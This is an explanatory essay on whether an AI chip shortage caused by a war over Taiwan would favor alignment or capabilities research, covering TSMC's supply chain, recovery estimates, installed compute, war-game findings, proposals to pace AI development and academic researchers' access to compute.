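# Whether an AI chip shortage after a Taiwan war would favor alignment or capabilities research

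## How AI depends on chips from Taiwan and what a war would stop

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the specialised chips that advanced AI systems run on. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and reserves the right to take by force. A war there could cut off the supply of new chips for years. People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether that would help safety work. Some expect a forced pause, a slowdown that no developer or government chose, during which safety work could catch up. Others expect safety researchers to lose their computing power first and armed forces to take much of what is left.

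Compute is the computing power needed to train, test and run AI systems. An AI chip is a processor built for that work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, and includes training stronger models. Alignment research aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of safety research, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and monitoring systems in use. Published compute figures usually cover safety research as a whole, so it is hard to tell from them how much compute goes to alignment alone.

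Whether a shortage would favor alignment depends on how much time the world gains and which research slows more. These two effects can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that very powerful systems are four years away and a shortage halves the speed of all AI research. The systems would then arrive in eight years. Governments would have four extra years to write laws, but alignment research would be no further along than it would have been without the shortage. Now suppose capability research drops to half speed and alignment research to a quarter. The systems would still arrive in eight years, but alignment researchers would have completed two years' worth of work instead of four, leaving the world worse prepared despite the extra time. Almost nobody has directly studied whether a shortage would favor alignment, so the evidence comes from supply data, models and partial precedents.

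### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not make them. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, and engineers design it for one manufacturing process, using specifications that the factory supplies. A designer who loses a factory therefore can't just send the same files to another one. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, adds that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's.

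The factory, known as a fab, prints the design onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate (a photomask), etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered, and repeat the process for the next layer. Advanced chips now take more than 1,000 steps, according to Nikkei reporting cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC at this stage, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The main exception is Huawei, which has its own manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 percent of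 AI chips in 2025.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised type that is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. A war in Taiwan would not by itself stop most of that production, but the memory companies ship their product to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), puts the processor and several stacks of memory onto a shared base that carries signals between them. Neither the processor nor the memory is usable without this step.

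Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and supply of all three has been tight since 2023. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. In an emergency, AI companies could not gain much by taking packaging capacity from other industries, because they already have nearly all of it.

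The last step, building the packaged chips into servers, also depends on Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, and AMD's Helios relies on Taiwanese firms such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026.

### Taiwan's share and Arizona's output

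*Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. That share includes chips from TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts Taiwan's own share of global advanced capacity at over 90 percent too, and says 87 percent of TSMC's employees work there. The staffing figure may matter as much as the other two, since a fab produces very little without its engineers.

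The main alternative is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC announced it in 2020, and the first fab reached high-volume production in late 2024, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. A second fab should begin making more advanced, 3-nanometer chips in 2027. Nanometer labels name generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer. In July 2026, chairman C.C. Wei added $100 billion to the Arizona plan, bringing it to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). When asked for a schedule on that call, he said it would depend on the market. He also said TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan.

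Figures for Arizona's output are mostly plans. In Morrow's *Arizona chip production lags behind global output as US trade deficit climbs* (2026), supply-chain professor Hitendra Chaturvedi expects about 100,000 wafers a month if everything goes to plan. TSMC promises "tens of thousands" a month and gives no current number. The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). Wei's target is about 30 percent of capacity at 2 nanometers and below once the Arizona site is complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. That target has no date, so it is compatible with Lien's forecast. The forecast came before the extra $100 billion, but new money in mid-2026 will not produce many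 wafers by 2029.

Packaging is the weaker point, because TSMC has been flying finished Arizona wafers back to Taiwan for it, according to TweakTown's *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*. The company plans packaging plants in Arizona, but the first was due to break ground only by the third quarter of 2026 and will focus on a different technique, so TrendForce expected CoWoS, the usual packaging for AI chips, to keep relying on Taiwan. Grunewald and Phenicie say Intel's rival method, EMIB, serves a similar purpose, though designers would have to rework their packages to use it. If war came soon, the Arizona fab could be running at full output with no way to get its wafers packaged into the usual kind of AI chip.

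### Blockade, capture and destruction

"A Taiwan war" covers at least three situations, and they would stop different things.

In a blockade, China keeps ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving the island. The fabs are intact and the engineers are still there, but finished chips and servers cannot get out. Memory, chemicals, spare parts and wafers from Arizona cannot get in, so production falls as stocks run out. Deliveries stop for the length of the blockade, which depends on politics, plus the time TSMC needs to restart its lines. In a blockade of a few months, AI companies would lose a quarter or two of new chips. For buyers, a blockade that lasted for years would be hard to distinguish from the loss of the fabs.

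The effects of an invasion that left the factories standing would be harder to predict. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) treat Chinese control of a working chip industry as a real possibility, distinct from cases in which fighting or an embargo by a US-led group of technology producers cuts off supply. In those cases, they expect a disruption substantially worse than the most intense phase of the COVID-19 pandemic.

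An embargo seems likely. SemiAnalysis presumes that Western governments and Japan would ban exports of chipmaking tools to a captured Taiwan, and Kumar notes that ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. Yadav and Reason, in a report on Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, point out that Chinese control would be of little use without willing engineers and a steady flow of imported inputs. They write that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them. Taiwanese staff could also quietly sabotage equipment, for instance by damaging photomasks. Captured fabs might therefore produce nothing. If they did run, China would decide who got the chips, and American companies would probably get none while the two countries remained enemies. In either case, American buyers would face a shortage of unknown length that would end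 only with a settlement or new capacity elsewhere.

Bombardment could also destroy the fabs by accident, and some people have proposed destroying them on purpose. Kumar mentions an argument, published in a US Army journal, for bombing TSMC's plants to keep them out of Chinese hands. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would demolish its own fabs. They argue that the threat would probably not deter Beijing and that carrying it out would ruin the economy and damage morale, so they consider targeted sabotage more credible. Destroying the fabs would rule out a quick restart after a ceasefire. Supply would recover only as fast as companies could build and staff fabs, packaging lines and server plants elsewhere.

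### How long replacement would take

Published estimates of that time run from under two years to fifteen.

The shortest estimate is that rival firms would take about 20 months to catch up with TSMC. This is somewhat plausible, since Samsung and Intel already run advanced fabs, by some accounts only a generation or two behind, and Nvidia used Samsung for some of its processors a few years ago. But matching TSMC's technology would not end a shortage unless these firms could also make enough chips.

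Forecasters estimating the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy) by 2043 considered the whole recovery sequence and concluded that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by "a handful of years". Nvidia would have to bid for manufacturing capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Engineers from both companies would then adapt the designs to Samsung's process, make new photomasks and fix early defects. After that, companies would still have to build enough fabs for all of TSMC's customers, while investors could not tell whether the war was about to spread or end.

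The forecasters' doubt that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce capacity is now out of date. By the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 22 percent, so AI companies would now be among the strongest bidders. But the same forecasters pointed out that if AI chips come to fill the rival fabs as well, there will be no spare capacity for Nvidia to buy at any price.

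The most pessimistic estimate, from 2022, is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. It rests on the argument that replacing Taiwan's industry would take trillions of dollars, that Samsung's and Intel's fabs also depend on Taiwanese inputs, and that know-how is the scarcest resource. TSMC's engineers achieve a high yield, or share of working chips per wafer, with processes that other companies have failed to master. New fabs without those engineers might open in three years and run badly for many more.

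TSMC's experience offers a rough check on all three estimates. Wei told analysts that developing a new technology, building the capacity and bringing it to volume now takes five to seven years, though rivals who already had a working process could skip some of that. TSMC's Arizona site took about four years from announcement to volume production, in peacetime and with the parent company's help. Twenty months therefore looks too short for anything except the first small supply of substitute chips. Fifteen years looks too long for AI chips, because the 2022 estimate covers all chips and came before Arizona was producing any, and because AI companies can pay more than almost anyone else for the chips that remain. Something like the "handful of years" seems the most defensible guess if the fabs are gone, assuming the war doesn't reach factories in the United States, South Korea and Japan.

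### The chips already in place

A war in Taiwan would stop deliveries of new chips, but data centers would keep running on the chips already installed. This stock of compute would shrink only later, as old chips fail or their owners retire them.

Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on chip specifications, so performance in real use can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, 2026.

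The stock is well above that now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Extrapolating that growth puts the stock near 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Google's TPUs alone added about 2 million in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly deliveries have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew about sixfold.

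If deliveries multiply by 2.5 each year, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent (1 − 1/2.5) of all the compute ever delivered, and the latest two years' chips make up 84 percent. With no new chips, the stock would stay roughly level instead of growing to 2.5 times its size after one year and more than six times after two. How much the loss of this planned growth slowed AI companies' research would depend on how far that research needs more compute each year. Epoch AI counts chips at delivery, but data centers take a while to bring some of them online, so usable compute would keep rising for a time after the last shipment.

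How long the stock would last is less certain. Epoch AI looked at leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. For all notable models, the median was closer to two years. Better chips kept arriving during this period, and companies moved their biggest training runs to them because they did more work per dollar and per watt, while the old chips went on running other jobs. With nothing newer to buy, companies would presumably keep training on the chips they had until those wore out. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts "several years" and that the exact figure is disputed. Most of today's chips would probably still work after a stoppage of two or three years, but many would wear out during one of ten years or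 more.

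## The case that a chip shortage would buy time for alignment

According to the forced-pause argument, capability research depends on a growing supply of compute, and a war over Taiwan would stop that growth. Alignment research depends more on people and ideas, so a shortage would slow it less. The gap between what AI systems can do and what researchers know about controlling them would then narrow, or at least grow more slowly.

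The argument concerns one side effect of a war, so someone can accept it without thinking the war would be good. A war over Taiwan could kill enormous numbers of people, set two nuclear-armed states against each other and badly damage the world economy.

### What each step needs

Developers make AI systems more capable by finding better algorithms and using more compute. A forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, quotes a forecast from the *AI 2027* scenario in which each accounts for about half of past progress. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, capabilities would advance about half as fast. Progress might slow further, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

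AI systems also do a growing share of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that more compute now means more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so a chip shortage would also be a shortage of researchers. However, a lab could move chips from serving customers to research and perhaps hardly slow down for the first year. The argument depends most on how much a halt in chip deliveries would slow capability research, and splitting past progress into halves is a crude way to estimate that.

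There is much stronger support for the claim that a war would stop the growth of compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats it as plain that a Chinese invasion would cut Western countries off from new chips. The fabs might stop even without much fighting. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expect the sanctions that followed an invasion to shut down most of the world's AI chip production. But the chips already installed would keep working, so labs could keep training models about as large as their current ones, which is less than a pause. The argument also requires the shortage to slow every serious competitor, and it may not slow China, which has its own chip factories.

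Dario Amodei's view of current models somewhat supports the claim that alignment research can manage with fewer chips. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, alignment researchers would still have those models to study and, if their employers allowed it, chips to run them on.

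Safety researchers might not need many chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 4 percent on research with little or no effect on capabilities, a category that includes safety work. A lab with those shares could protect all of its safety research through a severe shortage with little effect on its other work. The numbers are only an example, though, and a lab that could protect safety research might still choose not to.

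Automating alignment research weakens this step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that OpenAI once had a team, since disbanded, that aimed to automate this research, and that Anthropic's alignment researchers now give the same aim high priority. If AI agents are to do the research, then work that depended on "people and ideas" will also depend on compute. Alignment researchers needed few chips in 2023 but, if Amodei is right, had little worth studying. They now have plenty to study and may need far more chips to do it. So the step depends on how much compute alignment research needs today and on how labs divide compute during a shortage.

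### When the gap would narrow

Suppose a shortage lasts *D* years, during which capability research runs at a fraction *c* of its normal speed and alignment research at a fraction *a*, and both then return to normal. Any level of capability that labs would not have reached before the shortage ended arrives *D* × (1 − *c*) years late. By then, alignment researchers have done *D* × (*a* − *c*) more years' worth of work than they would have if that level had arrived on time.

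If a three-year shortage halved the speed of capability research (*c* = 0.5) and slowed alignment research by only a tenth (*a* = 0.9), powerful systems would arrive a year and a half late and alignment researchers would gain 1.2 years of work. If alignment research instead fell to 30 percent of its normal speed, the delay would be the same, but alignment researchers would have done 0.6 years less work than they would have without the shortage. An overhang, meaning unused potential such as better algorithms that labs could exploit as soon as chips returned, would reduce any gain.

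People who want AI development to slow down disagree about how much 1.2 years would be worth. Amodei believes spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for preparing a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. A forced pause of a few years could help a lot if Amodei is right. If the others are right, its main benefit would be giving governments time to agree on a longer pause, which would be hard to do during a war.

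### Who has argued it

Nobody seems to have published a full version of this argument, but a forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, comes fairly close. Its author points out that most AI forecasts either ignore a war over Taiwan or assume that it would be about AI. China might instead attack for older reasons, years before either government takes artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) seriously. Such a war "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI", and the post cites the 20-month and 15-year estimates of how long chip supply would take to recover. The author calls these thoughts mostly speculation and asks people with more knowledge to build proper models.

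The post's author does not go so far as to predict a gain for alignment. The author expects attacks on fabs and data centers, secret state projects and "little room for safety research" if American or Chinese leaders began to take AGI seriously during the war. In that case AI progress might slow a great deal, particularly if the two countries sabotaged each other, but alignment would still lose out.

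A lot therefore depends on whether governments already see AI as a security matter when the war begins. If they don't, the war is close to a plain supply shock, and the labs decide how to use the chips they have. That scenario has become less likely, because governments already negotiate about AI in peacetime and are unlikely to ignore it in a war. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence and American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

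Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also treat a Taiwan war as a possible cause of delay. Their paper, written for a contest on AI forecasts, estimates the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which they define strictly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must go right, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. One of the ten is that no war derails progress. They put the chance of such a derailment at 30 percent, with an invasion of Taiwan as their main example. They also expect the danger of war to rise as AGI gets closer, because a country that sees a rival about to build it has reason to attack.

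The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4 percent. The risk of war accounts for little of this low result, which would still be below 0.6 percent without it. The paper is evidence that two informed forecasters took a war-driven delay seriously in 2023, but weaker evidence that such a delay would be long. It is no evidence that alignment researchers would use the time well, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated when AGI would arrive, not how safe it would be.

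### What happened in the Intelligence Rising games

War games are one of the few ways to watch people respond to the loss of Taiwan's factories. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players usually formed four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn covered two years. A team could take up to two policy actions of any kind, openly or in secret, and divided its research capacity among technologies on a fixed tree that led to radically transformative AI. A facilitator then decided what happened, often with dice. A team that deployed the most advanced AI rolled to determine whether that AI was safe.

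In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for compute, and its military seized TSMC's factories. American and other Western companies fell back significantly because they could get chips only from plants elsewhere. In some games China restarted the factories and gained compute. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Taiwan was generally important but not decisive, and that supply disruptions slowed AI without stopping it. The disruptions also made the world less stable. In one game, a Chinese blockade slowed the American companies and the US response raised tensions further, although the two sides contained the escalation.

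So the games support the forced-pause argument's claim about a slowdown but contradict its claim about safety. According to the facilitators, military conflict "never improves endgame scenarios". It destroyed data centers, the teams lost skilled people and safety research, and the survivors had a strong reason to deploy their systems in a hurry. But when players agreed to pause development before AGI, the outcome was often better, because they used the pause to check that their systems were safe. Such agreements were rare. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to hold back over safety concerns, and no team ever took it, so extra time would do little to improve safety among people who behave as these players did.

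None of this is strong evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged what each action did and wrote up what they remembered, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. If Western companies fell behind in a game after losing Taiwan, that was partly because a facilitator ruled that they would. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, many already working or training in AI. Nobody compared matched games with and without a chip shortage.

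Another weakness of the design is that, for most of the period, the game combined researchers, data and compute into a single stock of research capacity. Teams drew on this stock for both safety work and new capabilities, so a chip shortage cut the resources for both. The forced-pause argument depends on alignment research needing less compute than capability research, and this design could not test whether it does.

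### Forced and chosen slowdowns

In 2026, slowing AI on purpose became a mainstream proposal. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The letter said that society might need the "option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. In September, an essay by Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, he added proposals for legislation but still called a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable".

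One advantage of a war over these plans is that nobody has to volunteer. It might also slow AI more than anything a lab has done by choice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research carries on. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model can help improve later ones. Lifland expects that to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. By comparison, the three-year shortage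 in the earlier example would delay powerful systems by a year and a half.

But a shortage only makes compute scarce, while a deliberate plan also sets rules for how it is used. Dean and Larsen would cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute. The 66 percent includes 64 percent used directly for research and 2 percent used to serve customers whose data the lab then trains on. Most of the freed compute would go to customers, whose share would rise from 19 to 51 percent. Research that does not advance capabilities and programs that watch for misuse would each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

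To compare this with a war, suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and in peacetime would have 250 a year later, in line with the recent growth in deliveries. In a war, suppose it gets no new chips and keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions.

| Use of compute | Today | After a year, no war and no plan | After a year under Dean and Larsen's example | After a year of war, shares unchanged |
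|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66 | 165 | 50 | 66 |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4 | 10 | 27.5 | 4 |
| Everything else | 30 | 75 | 172.5 | 30 |

Capability research gets a similar amount of compute under the plan and in the war, far below the 165 units it would otherwise have had. Safety research and related work get almost seven times as much under the plan as in the war. A lab's managers could choose to raise safety's share during a war, but a shortage wouldn't require them to. Other proposals also include a rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety work that outsiders can inspect. The think tank IFP would have governments set thresholds for risky automated research and encourage any lab that crosses one to move resources to safer uses, such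 as putting existing AI to work.

Compliance with a rule about compute has to be checked. Dean and Larsen want labs to log every job they run, classify it as capability work or not, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without such figures, a company could promise almost any kind of slowdown and break it on chips that nobody is watching. The proposed international agreement would go further by having governments locate existing AI chips, because stopping new ones would leave so many in use. In a war those chips would stay where they are, and governments would have good reasons to hide what they were doing with them.

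The plans also differ from a wartime shortage in how they end. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They want governments to spend that year setting up a more lasting policy. Under the proposed international agreement, leaders could end the halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls even a voluntary pause a "blunder" if developers later resume in a worse position, and prefers plans that let people adjust the speed of AI development as risks change. Nobody could adjust a wartime shortage in that way, because it would end when factories recovered, whether or not alignment researchers were ready.

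The most serious loss would probably be cooperation between rivals. A country can slow down more safely if it is ahead. Parrack argues that the United States can do so because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A war would stop most of the deliveries that keep this advantage growing, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI.

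The post that quoted the *AI 2027* forecast includes a simulation of the result. It gives an American and a Chinese lab the growth rates of that scenario, cuts the American lab's new chips by a factor of up to 18 after an invasion, and adds up the research each lab completes. In one run, with an invasion in March 2026 and the theft of an important American model, the American lead shrinks to three months, which is too short for a careful slowdown. That date has passed, and the result follows partly from an assumption in the code, which cuts the American lab's supply of new chips but leaves the Chinese lab's growing about fivefold a year, even though China would lose Taiwan's chips too. The simulation still shows how a shortage that slowed the leader more than its rival could leave the leader with no time to spend on alignment.

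Even if both sides slowed equally, they would still have to agree on how to use the time. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. A war over Taiwan would make that agreement much harder to reach, and the new incident hotline might be one of the first things lost.

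## The case that universities and independent safety groups would lose compute first

The forced-pause argument assumes that alignment researchers would still have chips during a shortage. Many of them work at universities and nonprofits. Scarce chips tend to go to buyers with money, long contracts and ties to the supplier, all of which university departments and small nonprofits usually lack. On this view, outside researchers would lose their compute soon after a war began, while frontier labs kept training models on the chips they already had.

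Safety teams inside the labs might carry on through a shortage, but outside researchers can publish findings that a lab would rather keep private. These outsiders were already falling behind without a shortage. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies and the top 50 universities had increased their participation in AI research since 2012, when deep learning took off. It attributed the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to a "compute divide". According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), academic-only teams have become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). One result is that influential models get less outside scrutiny.

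Nobody appears to have modelled how a Taiwan war would affect universities and independent safety groups. The nearest precedent is the shortage of Nvidia's H100 in 2023 and 2024.

### The H100 shortage

By the summer of 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, nearly every company building language models wanted H100s. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, estimated that the likely buyers wanted about 432,000 chips, worth roughly $15 billion. Pascal called this a guess and warned that it counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the startup renting from it. AIwire (2023) put the price of a chip at about $30,000 and the year's spending at $16.5 billion, which implies about 550,000 chips. On those numbers, a year's supply would have roughly covered demand. But Nvidia expected much of that supply in the second half of the year, and some companies feared a shortage and ordered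 chips they didn't yet need.

TSMC could make enough processors but couldn't do the CoWoS packaging fast enough. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, said that Nvidia had not misjudged demand and that wafers were not the problem, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, also attributed the shortage to packaging and expected it to last about a year and a half, as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC*.

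A startup that ordered 5,000 H100s in August 2023 could expect most of them in four or five months and the rest by about six. Those were good terms, since some providers had already sold out until the end of the year. A server with eight H100s cost between $300,000 and $380,000. Rental prices varied a lot between providers. Oracle quoted one buyer nearly $4 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor, almost twice Google's price for the same chip and commitment.

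Nvidia raised H100 prices somewhat, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, and Pascal concluded that who got the chips depended on whom Nvidia preferred. Nvidia set an allocation for each customer and wanted to know who would end up using the chips. If a cloud company brought in a startup that Nvidia was excited about, Nvidia would often give the cloud company extra chips for that startup. It preferred well-known brands and founders with strong track records, and it was reportedly reluctant to send large shipments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing rival chips. Customers who committed to bigger orders and paid more up front got more chips. Pascal relied heavily on unnamed executives and marked some of this as speculation, so the details may be wrong.

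CoreWeave, a young cloud company that Nvidia had invested in, shows how much a relationship with Nvidia helped. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* reports that CoreWeave ordered between 35,000 and 40,000 H100s and borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral. Pascal believed CoreWeave had more H100s than Google's cloud business. Inflection AI, also backed by Nvidia, expected to have 22,000 running by December.

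Startups without such a backer went from one provider to the next. Those renting from the smaller clouds typically signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand chips. Even rich companies rationed chips. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs, probably because OpenAI was using so many.

Pascal's tally of likely buyers includes trading firms and a defense startup but no university. Universities were buying on a much smaller scale. In 2024, Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs for all its work while Meta was trying to acquire 350,000, according to ITPro Today. Small orders may even have helped universities get servers sooner. In 2023, eight-chip servers took a long time to arrive because demand was high, but four-chip servers arrived quickly, and many Australian universities usually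 use four-chip servers, as *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports.

Liu's forecast implied that the shortage would ease around early 2025, but H100s became much easier to get during 2024, as TSMC added packaging capacity and companies that had reserved too many chips began renting them out. Wafers, packaging and memory stayed in short supply because demand moved to newer chips.

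### What academics had during the shortage

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed picture of academic compute from this period. It surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024, about 60 percent of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to any H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and some waited two or three days for a job to start. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster could not run a job across more than one server, which rules out a lot of work on larger models.

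Academics had little rented compute to lose, because 85 percent of those surveyed had no budget for cloud computing. Universities buy hardware instead, partly because owning it is cheaper. An eight-A100 server cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The survey's sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to answer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) nevertheless relies on this survey for data on academic AI researchers' access to GPUs. Because Khandelwal and colleagues asked only once, the answers can't show whether the shortage reduced that access. Universities may have had too little compute both before and after it.

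An earlier CSET survey suggests otherwise. Academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers but using similar amounts of hardware, and both groups were about equally worried about not having enough in the future. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. But CSET published the survey in spring 2023, before the shortage was at its worst, and a typical industry researcher doesn't work at a frontier lab with tens of thousands of GPUs. The heaviest users worried most, so the averages may poorly represent the groups that do the most compute-intensive safety research.

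Access is also uneven among universities. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 percent of users and three-quarters of computing time on US national research machines between 2014 and 2023. In a shortage, a safety researcher at Harvard would be in a very different position from one at a small college. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster and worked with four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

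### The market in 2026

Compute is scarce again in 2026, and prices are rising. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced in September that it would raise on-demand prices for some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. In the previous quarter, Nebius had signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each. Customers who reserve large clusters for several months can still get a discount, but a research group that rents eight GPUs for two weeks pays the on-demand price.

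In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 an hour in advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, renting four H100s all year would cost about $96,000. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a four-H100 machine at $130,000, so a group renting continuously would spend that much in about 16 months.

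The shortage may be worse for large users than for small ones. Elon Musk, whose companies rent out compute, said in December that rents for large clusters with fast connections were rising sharply while smaller, slower ones were getting cheaper. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), buyers looking for 1,024 or more well-connected chips could not find enough even at a premium. Musk has an interest in how people see this market, but if he is right, the kind of compute most academics need is getting cheaper, and only the few outside groups that want to train or run very large models would be in trouble.

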